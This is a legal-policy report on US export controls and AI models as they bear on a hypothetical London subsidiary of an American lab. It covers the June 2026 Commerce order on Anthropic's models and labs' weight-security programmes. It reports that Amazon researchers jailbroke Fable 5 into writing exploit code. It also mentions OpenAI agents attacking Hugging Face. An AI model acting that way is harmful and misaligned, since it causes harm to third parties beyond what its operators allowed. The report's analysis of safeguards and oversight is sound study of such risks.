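Using a model through an interface is a separate matter from receiving its weights, and whether that counts as an export is disputed.

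### Restrictions on users, uses and American staff

The most important remaining limits are in part 744 of the EAR, which restricts certain uses and users. Many apply to EAR99 items, and they bind anyone who handles an item subject to the EAR, including an English company and its British staff.

LondonCo would need a licence to supply its parent's weights if it knew the customer would use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, certain missiles, or the military intelligence services of China and several other countries.

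On its Entity List, BIS lists foreign organisations that can receive specified items only under licence. For many of them, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large language models. If a LondonCo researcher emailed American weights or unpublished training code to a friend at Zhipu, LondonCo could be in breach, even though the same email to most other Chinese companies would need no licence.

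According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in May 2025 that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training a model for a customer headquartered in China, if the model might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Listing would be far worse for a lab than a fine, because the lab could lose access to American chips and software.

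Another EAR rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids people to deal with an item if they know that someone broke the EAR in making or moving it. In the same month BIS applied this rule to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which it said had probably been produced in breach of US controls. Wiley Rein notes that the prohibition covers people outside the United States. LondonCo would therefore risk breaking US law if it trained a model on Ascend chips in Britain, even if British law allowed it to buy them.

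The EAR also regulates some work by US persons even when it involves no American item. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies incorporated in the United States, and the foreign branches of those companies. LondonCo is a separate English company, so it is not a US person, although its parent is.

US persons need a licence from BIS to support nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, certain missile projects and some foreign military intelligence services. Ordinary employment can count as support if the employee knows that the work may help one of them. In October 2022 BIS extended similar restrictions to work that helps Chinese factories make advanced chips, and American engineers at several Chinese companies reportedly stopped work within days.

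### The November 2026 rule in a British data centre

The rule that removed the control on weights added one on computing power. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there filled with Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

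The new section 744.24 applies to data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

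TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the 12,000,000 threshold when it provides the listed customers with a 758th H100, or a 334th chip if it uses Nvidia's newer B200. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let a company export more than twice that much computing power to one customer each year without a licence.

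The threshold counts only the computing power that goes to listed customers. A British data centre with 50,000 H100s and no such customers isn't affected, while a small one that rents out 800 to a Chinese company is. Splitting the 800 between two linked sites doesn't avoid the threshold, because BIS adds them together.

The rule also covers how the chips are used after they are sold. If a British operator buys chips to serve local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and that American-owned data centres get no exception. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to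 get a licence if they want to continue.

An operator also has to know who owns its customers, because suppliers must check this before they ship. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, so a supplier that wants to stay compliant will probably refuse the sale.

LondonCo can rent any number of chips in Britain for its own research because its ultimate parent is American. The Chinese researcher can use 2,000 of them without triggering the rule, which depends on where a company is headquartered, not on its employees' nationality.

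LondonCo's customers could still bring its data centre under the control. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that the control extends to a data centre whose customer trains models for, or provides them to, a company from a listed country. If LondonCo trained a model in Britain for a Chinese-owned retailer, the data centre might have to count the chips involved. It is less clear how to count them if the retailer only sent questions to a model that thousands of other businesses were using at the same time.

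Computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content is exempt if the supplier reports it to BIS. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content, so it is of little use to a frontier lab's customers.

The rule otherwise places few restrictions on the UK. It restores licence requirements for advanced chips going to three groups of more sensitive countries and extends them to five other countries, including Singapore and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The UK is not among them. A supplier can ship chips to a British data centre without a licence unless it has reason to expect a restricted user or use.

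The rule doesn't tell the data centre to protect anyone's weights.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the doubt over BIS's powers

BIS may not have had the legal authority to make all of this rule. For years it told cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control remote access to chips and other technologies through cloud services. Critics can fairly cite that lobbying as a sign that BIS did not already have this power.

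WilmerHale point out that the bill had some support from both parties but had not become law when the rule came out. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS can reasonably defend part of the rule. The EAR already defined an in-country transfer as a change in an item's use or user, and an operator that switches its chips from British to Chinese customers has arguably changed both. The argument is weaker for an operator that has served the same Chinese customers since it opened, because neither the use nor the user has changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such an operator would break by continuing without a licence.

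BIS has also said that a 2023 restriction already covered some of this business. The restriction applied to chips exported "for" a Chinese company, which BIS now reads to include chips for a data centre where the company uses more than half the computing power. National Law Review harshly criticises this reading because it means that companies were breaking a rule they had little reason to think applied to them. BIS has nevertheless told those in breach to report themselves.

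A company would struggle to challenge the rule in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most of the usual grounds for suing an agency. A British operator might ignore the rule, but it would soon need newer chips, and BIS could stop American suppliers from selling it any. Most operators will presumably comply, whatever their legal view of the rule.

### What this means for LondonCo's three researchers

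Suppose the parent gives all three of LondonCo's researchers access to the weights and training code of its newest model. As of December 2026, the weights and code are probably EAR99, so the parent needs no licence to send them to London. LondonCo needs none to show them to any of the three, unless it knows of a forbidden use or one of the researchers is working for a restricted organisation.

If the code includes a component on the Commerce Control List that can go to Britain without a licence but not to China, the British and American researchers can keep working. For the Chinese researcher, LondonCo must get a licence, fit him within one of the exclusions for employees, or deny him access to the component. Denying access is often the cheapest option, and a cautious company may restrict him much more than the law requires.

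If the British researcher reads the component in California, that counts as a deemed export to Britain, which is allowed because the component can go to Britain anyway. The researcher must still follow the EAR when handling American technology, and needs the same licence as anyone else to send it to a company on the Entity List.

The American researcher can see everything, but her citizenship limits the work she can do. Suppose LondonCo agrees to help a foreign government with missile guidance, using a model built entirely in Britain with nothing American in it. British law might allow the project under an export licence, and her British colleague could work on it. If US rules bar US persons from supporting the project, she would need permission from BIS even to help with the software. A deliberate breach can carry up to 20 years in an American prison. LondonCo would be wise to keep her off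 the project and to make sure that nobody at the parent approves or supervises it, since the executives there are US persons too.

Much depends on the Chinese researcher's immigration status. If Britain grants him permanent residence, BIS should treat him as British when he reads American code in King's Cross. LondonCo could then show him the listed component without a licence, even though he would still be a Chinese citizen.

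## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models

LondonCo's parent can share an ordinary frontier model with its London staff without a US licence, but the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company in one afternoon. It did this to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 with an is-informed letter, a notice that a company now needs a licence for a named item. The letter covered Anthropic's two newest models and all foreign persons worldwide. Commerce withdrew it 18 days later, and the letter's legal basis is still in doubt.

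### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

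Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21pm on a Friday in Washington (10.21pm in London). Bloomberg later saw a copy, and its account appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date for the licence requirement.

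Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. In theory, it could have kept them running for Americans in the United States, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's foreign employees and that its other models would stay available.

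Officials may have wanted a complete shutdown. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* mentions reports, without naming a source, that Washington meant to force Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them. If that is right, Commerce was using an export power to recall a product. That could matter in court, because export law gives Commerce no general power over what an American company sells to Americans in the United States.

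The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including a much smaller one of its own, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had a product to defend, and the Amazon report doesn't appear to be public.

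### How Anthropic got the order lifted

Anthropic negotiated with officials almost daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex listed the institutions. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but it did not cover Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

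On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He announced on X that this followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

On Commerce's reading of the law, these were the licence requirements at each stage:

| Who wanted access | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
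|---|---|---|---|
| A British employee of Anthropic in London | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | None |
| An American employee of Anthropic in London | Licence for both models, because London is abroad | Licence for Fable 5; unclear for Mythos 5 | None |
| A British company | Licence for both models | Licence for both models | None |
| A foreign employee of a US institution on the list | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | None |

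The order left Anthropic's American employees in London in an odd position. Anthropic described it as a ban on access by foreign nationals, but the letter also covered exports to any foreign destination, whoever received them. Read literally, it allowed an American to use Fable 5 in San Francisco but not in King's Cross. The second letter then exempted Anthropic's "foreign national employees", which did not include Americans in London. Lutnick presumably didn't mean to treat them worse than their British colleagues, and the problem lasted only four days.

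Partners abroad did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5 when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government to expand access to other American and international members of Glasswing.

Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers, and said this blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic then published four commitments to the US government:

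- *Early access.* For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, designated officials will get expanded access to the models and their safeguards before broad release. Anthropic will assign technical staff to work alongside them.
- *Warnings.* Anthropic will quickly notify officials of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
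- *Joint research.* It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for official tests.
- *Common standards.* It will help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

According to DW, Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Some of Anthropic's commitments, such as early access to models and joint research, resemble what Google DeepMind offered Britain in its memorandum. The US government got Anthropic's commitments after taking two of the company's products off the market, whereas Britain got DeepMind's by asking. Anthropic's published commitments do not cover how it guards its model weights or vets its staff, in London or anywhere else.

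### Two legal grounds and a worldwide rule

Commerce cited one provision of a statute and one of its own regulations.

The statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls and expressly includes, as an example, informing a person that they need a licence. That helps the government because it suggests that Congress expected some controls to begin with a letter. But the power applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. Commerce sent its letter three days after Anthropic released the models, so a challenger could fairly ask when that process had taken place.

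The regulation, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach or support the work of a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This power can cover EAR99 items, which the models probably were.

Britain, France and Canada are not among those countries. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown acknowledges that the models' reported ability to carry out cyberattacks gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it calls using these grounds to impose a licence requirement on every foreign person "without precedent". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would support.

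The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer could use a chatbot from outside China, by opening an account in London or paying someone there to do it. Semafor reported that US officials were worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That explains why Commerce might look beyond China's borders, and it would be a decent reason to restrict particular customers, but it is a weaker reason for barring Anthropic's own British engineers. It also doesn't explain why the original order made no exception for AISI, which had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards at Anthropic's invitation.

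Commerce also had to treat the models as covered by the EAR. Mayer Brown says this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the 2018 Act, technology is information "necessary" to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one.

US sanctions law may not be a better fit. The Treasury already uses it to bar the supply of some cloud-based services to Russia, but the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, protects the free flow of "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers. The Harvard essay concludes that no single American legal power squarely supports what Commerce did.

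### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

When a bank clerk in London types a question to Fable 5, a server in the United States computes the answer and sends back text, while the model's weights stay on the server. The US Commerce Department required a licence for this exchange, as though Anthropic had sent the clerk the model.

BIS had long taken a different view of ordinary software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, provided the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the industry relied widely on those opinions and that they were still on BIS's website in June 2026. An agency can change its position, but a letter to one company is an awkward way to do so while the earlier advice is still posted.

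BIS's rules on "release" support the same conclusion. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The bank clerk never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce could argue that selling access to Fable 5 eventually gives away part of the model, even if the clerk never sees the weights, because customers could distill it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions, which transfers some of the original's abilities without copying its weights. Anthropic has accused foreign labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models.

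The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code, or compiled programs. With much work, a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the EAR still excludes object code from the deemed export rule. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation shouldn't make answering questions a release.

That argument is good for a British citizen using Fable 5 in New York but weaker for the clerk in London. The object-code exclusion applies to releases that count as exports because of the recipient's nationality. Sending object code out of the United States, physically or electronically, is still an ordinary export. The clerk's best argument is the simpler one in the cloud opinions, that only the model's answers left the United States.

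The risk of distillation also justifies only a much narrower rule than the one Commerce made. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so a limit on bulk use or closer checks on large customers would address it. The clerk's ten questions a day would be of little use for training a rival model.

Another theory is that the model's answers can themselves be exports. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in his Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that an answer might be "technology" if it contained information necessary to develop or use something the EAR controls, such as software for cyberattacks. This avoids the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. If Fable 5 gave a customer in London working instructions for controlled hacking software, Anthropic might well have exported those instructions.

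But most answers are not like that. Requiring a licence for every answer would make sense only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were. The Harvard essay also points out that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help develop.

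Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein see the Remote Access Security Act as further evidence against Commerce. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked power over remote access. This evidence is useful but limited, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and one chamber's opinion in 2026 doesn't settle what Congress meant in 2018.

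Commerce's critics have the better case on ordinary remote use. Rozenshtein calls the framework for the order "facially plausible" but doubts that remote use is an export, and the Harvard essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". These doubts were of little practical use to Anthropic in June, because its executives would have risked criminal prosecution if they had ignored the letter to test Commerce's theory.

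BIS has not since made the theory a general rule. Its November rule on data centres controls chips, so it doesn't depend on treating each remote session as an export. Commerce would probably have to send another letter to cut off another model.

### Staff who can reach the weights

The legal position is different for a lab's own researchers because some of them work with the model's weights and code. It depends on how much access each researcher has.

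An employee in London who can only ask the model questions is in much the same position as a customer. Commerce's case would be strongest if an employee copied the weights to a British server, since that would be an export whatever her nationality.

A researcher in King's Cross who retrains a model on American servers or examines its internal workings falls between these two cases. The Harvard essay says that access to the weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control. This is still open to some argument, because she may run experiments on the weights without ever looking at the numbers. But these experiments can show her how the model works, and she will usually see source code and technical documents too. Few lawyers would tell her employer that the cloud opinions protected it.

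Commerce could therefore write a more defensible order than the June letter by limiting it to weights and code. British banks and hospitals would keep their chatbots, but most researchers in a London lab could lose access to the models they work on. Such an order to Google could cut off Google DeepMind's London staff from any Gemini weights that are in the United States or came from there. It might not cover weights trained from scratch in Britain, since they may not be subject to the EAR.

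Rozenshtein warns that a control on model weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Such a control would also make it harder for American labs to hire foreigners. These effects may explain why Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restrictions before he restored public access to Fable 5.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

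Anthropic complied with the Commerce order and negotiated, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. One of its customers, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June (case 1:26-cv-02225). Legion asked a judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

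MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to building and running its platform. Legion, which has employees in Canada, argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5 and its outputs were protected informational materials.

No court appears to have published a ruling on any of this. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and American courts generally decide only live disputes, so Legion would have had trouble persuading a judge to vacate controls that no longer existed. However, a defendant can't always end a case by stopping what it was doing if it might start again. Legion could have cited Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

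Legion would also have faced the 2018 Act's limits on lawsuits against BIS, which rule out the most obvious ways to challenge an unexplained letter. Courts can still hear a claim that Commerce acted wholly outside its statutory powers, but they seldom accept one.

### London during the order

Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London that spring, most of them presumably neither US citizens nor permanent residents. On Commerce's reading, the order barred those staff from Mythos 5 until the exemption of 26 June and from Fable 5 until the withdrawal of 30 June. Anthropic has not described how it enforced this in its London office. American staff in California could lawfully have kept working with the models, and some probably had to, since Anthropic was building the new classifier at the time.

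British customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that if such orders became frequent, British companies that build products on American models would fall behind their competitors. For most of the 18 days the June order lasted, though, American companies couldn't use the models either.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access. The Telegraph quoted a single unnamed source as saying there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) describes the source as close to President Trump. City AM also reported that administration officials expected to lift the restrictions for everyone or not at all. There seems to be no on-record refusal from the White House,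 but later events were consistent with the reporting. The exemption of 26 June went to American institutions, and Britain got Fable 5 back on the same day as the rest of the world.

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU, too, lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, French president Emmanuel Macron led talks with leaders and AI executives about supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

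British ministers responded mainly by calling for more British technology. Narayan, the AI minister, said that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain", and that this showed why the country needed its own AI capability. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security had made Britain critically vulnerable. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported that Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not directly address the security concern. She said Britain should build strength in technologies "that no one else can do without".

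That is a long-term plan. In June the government could do little except ask, because none of its powers over LondonCo or its American counterparts could make Anthropic restore a service that US law forbade it to provide.

### AISI and Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, again only to approved Glasswing partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model to test beforehand, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time an Anthropic model had not gone through AISI's pre-release tests. The Next Web could not verify the report independently (*Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*), but AISI's later letter on who had access to the model supports the central claim.

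Commerce had withdrawn its order two months earlier, and no new export control on Mythos 5.1 is publicly known. Anthropic did not publicly explain why it held the model back, and may have done so by choice or because officials asked it to. British officials reportedly feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies. The White House request that Politico's anonymous sources described would be consistent with such a shift.

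OpenAI's conduct complicates that explanation. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release in the same few weeks. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro this on the record, so it is better established than anything reported about the White House's request. Either the request came too late to affect Astra, or the two companies responded to it differently, or Anthropic had reasons of its own.

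An informal request would be harder for Britain to contest than the June order. The Commerce Department issued that order in writing, named the models and set out how to apply for a licence. If a company quietly agreed to send a model to Washington first, British officials would have no decision to appeal or licence to apply for.

Commentators disagreed about what the decision meant for AISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come" and said that a UK strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered the decision a loss for safety generally, because AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI's April tests of Mythos's preview version support his point. AISI found that the preview was the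 first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but Bloomberg reported that it did not have Mythos 5.1 either. That makes it less likely that Anthropic singled out Britain.

The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next frontier launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Anthropic has since begun selling another model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, but it is unclear whether AISI tested it first.

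## Parent-company security programmes and how they apply in London

The June order cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from two models in one evening. Ordinarily, though, the US parent company decides what researchers in its London lab can access. Its security rules cover matters that British law mostly leaves alone, such as who may copy model weights and how closely the company monitors its staff. US states have begun to require the largest developers to publish and follow such rules. British law limits how the parent can apply them to people in London.

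### How a rule made in California reaches King's Cross

Suppose the security team at LondonCo's parent decides that nobody may copy the newest model's weights without a colleague's approval. The team can change the setting remotely in the group's access system, without asking LondonCo's board, and the rule applies to LondonCo's three researchers the next time they log in.

Google's security programme can apply in London because researchers there use the same kind of account as their colleagues in California. The system checks who the user is, what her job requires and whether the company manages her laptop. Google has relied on checks like these for years and gives no special trust to people on its office network, so a researcher need not have more access at a Google DeepMind desk than in a hotel room.

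Anthropic (2026) still publishes the security plans it drew up in October 2024, which it called non-binding, though many of the controls were already in place. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would have to justify the request, confirm it with a hardware device and get another employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. Laptops would run only approved software and would lose access if they missed critical security updates. Anthropic also planned to use fake model weights as bait for intruders and to search its premises for listening devices, which is the only one of these measures that needs somebody in London.

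A lab can also slow down the connection out of the data centre. If the line were a thousand times slower, transferring LondonCo's weights would take more than nine days instead of 13 minutes. This gives the people watching the network time to notice the transfer, and it hardly affects a researcher who only sends commands and reads results.

The parent company can also run the monitoring centrally. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders".

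The parent can also enforce its policies by legal means. LondonCo's employment contracts can require staff to follow group policies, and a services agreement between the two companies can oblige LondonCo to enforce them. If LondonCo's directors refused, the parent could replace them by a simple majority vote, though it would rarely need to because it owns the systems.

The parent depends on LondonCo most to protect the copy of the weights in Britain. Someone has to guard the building, and if LondonCo's own engineers hold the administrator passwords, access controls set in California may not stop them from copying the weights. The parent can reduce this risk by keeping the decryption keys itself.

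### What each company promises about its weights

Google and Anthropic both refer to a five-level security scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. Security Level 1 (SL1) is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 their top-priority operations.

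Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) adds an intermediate level, SL2+, which is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It may include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a team that looks for insider threats. Google recommends SL2+ once a model could cause severe harm by helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or by manipulating people. It recommends SL3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once a model could fully automate, at similar cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI.

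Google recommends only SL2+ security for a model that is very good at cyberattacks, though it accepts that well-resourced states might want one. It reasons that defenders could use AI and adapt after a theft, and that stronger security would slow innovation. British officials responsible for hospital networks might weigh these considerations differently. Google can also accept less than the recommended level if it judges the existing security "adequate", for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

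Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them as measures to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risks behind the standard came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable for weapons risks, but it doesn't address employees recruited by foreign intelligence services, who are one of the main concerns of protective security.

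The current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, commits Anthropic to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic thinks the whole industry should reach roughly SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. Its own plans for the AI research threshold include ambitious security research projects and the central logs, which should catch some of the insiders that the ASL-3 standard left out.

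OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets new legal requirements. It lists controls but doesn't specify which class of attacker they should stop. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access and keeps logs. It also screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity and, by default, restricts outgoing connections from the isolated environments where models run.

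OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out when its models need stronger safeguards. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it increased testing of its security controls. The same month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

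| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection for weights | SL2+ for dangerous misuse capabilities | ASL-3 or better | Listed controls, with no RAND level |
| Attackers it should withstand | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | ASL-3 as narrowed in 2025 left out sophisticated and state-recruited insiders | Insiders and outsiders, with no stated level of skill |
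| What triggers more | AI substantially accelerates AI progress (SL3) or automates research teams (SL4) | Novel weapons or automated AI research; SL4 is a recommendation to the whole industry | High or Critical capability |
| Who decides | An unnamed "governance function" approves releases | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; a board committee oversees them |

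All three companies decide for themselves when a model has crossed a threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of OpenAI's framework put the models at Critical. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which had no part in the attack.

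Anthropic has a somewhat stronger internal check. If it justifies going ahead mainly by comparing its risks with those of other developers, it also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management. Google gives much less detail.

### Where governments and offices appear

The three companies' documents do not set out separate security rules for London. Google refers to governments only in general terms. It may consult them, and it aims to tell "appropriate government authorities" if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. Anthropic says it may withhold parts of its risk reports from the public because of export controls and national security restrictions. Its "regular-clearance" staff category is the company's own and doesn't mean that British officials have vetted anyone.

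OpenAI is the most specific about which of its companies is responsible for what. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The Irish company's directors oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes, and they receive material changes to the framework. OpenAI UK Ltd does research for its parent but has no comparable role, because Britain has no equivalent of the EU rules that require a responsible company.

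### The American duties behind the programmes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important American law for weight security. It applies in full to a developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

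SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer with weak protections would comply with this part of the law if it described them honestly and applied them. It could be in breach if it promised two-person approval and let its London staff bypass it, because the framework covers its models wherever its staff work.

Affiliates matter under SB 53 mainly because their sales, including LondonCo's, count towards the $500 million revenue threshold. The duties fall on whichever company is the developer. If the parent trained the model, California can hold the parent responsible for a lapse in King's Cross without imposing any duties on LondonCo. If LondonCo trained a large enough model, it could be a developer in its own right, and would probably argue that California had no authority to regulate an English company's work in England.

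Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model from London and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not have to be reported.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It would therefore cover a model that New Yorkers can use, even if the weights were in Britain. It might not cover a research model used only in London and California, even though a lab's unreleased models are often the ones most worth stealing.

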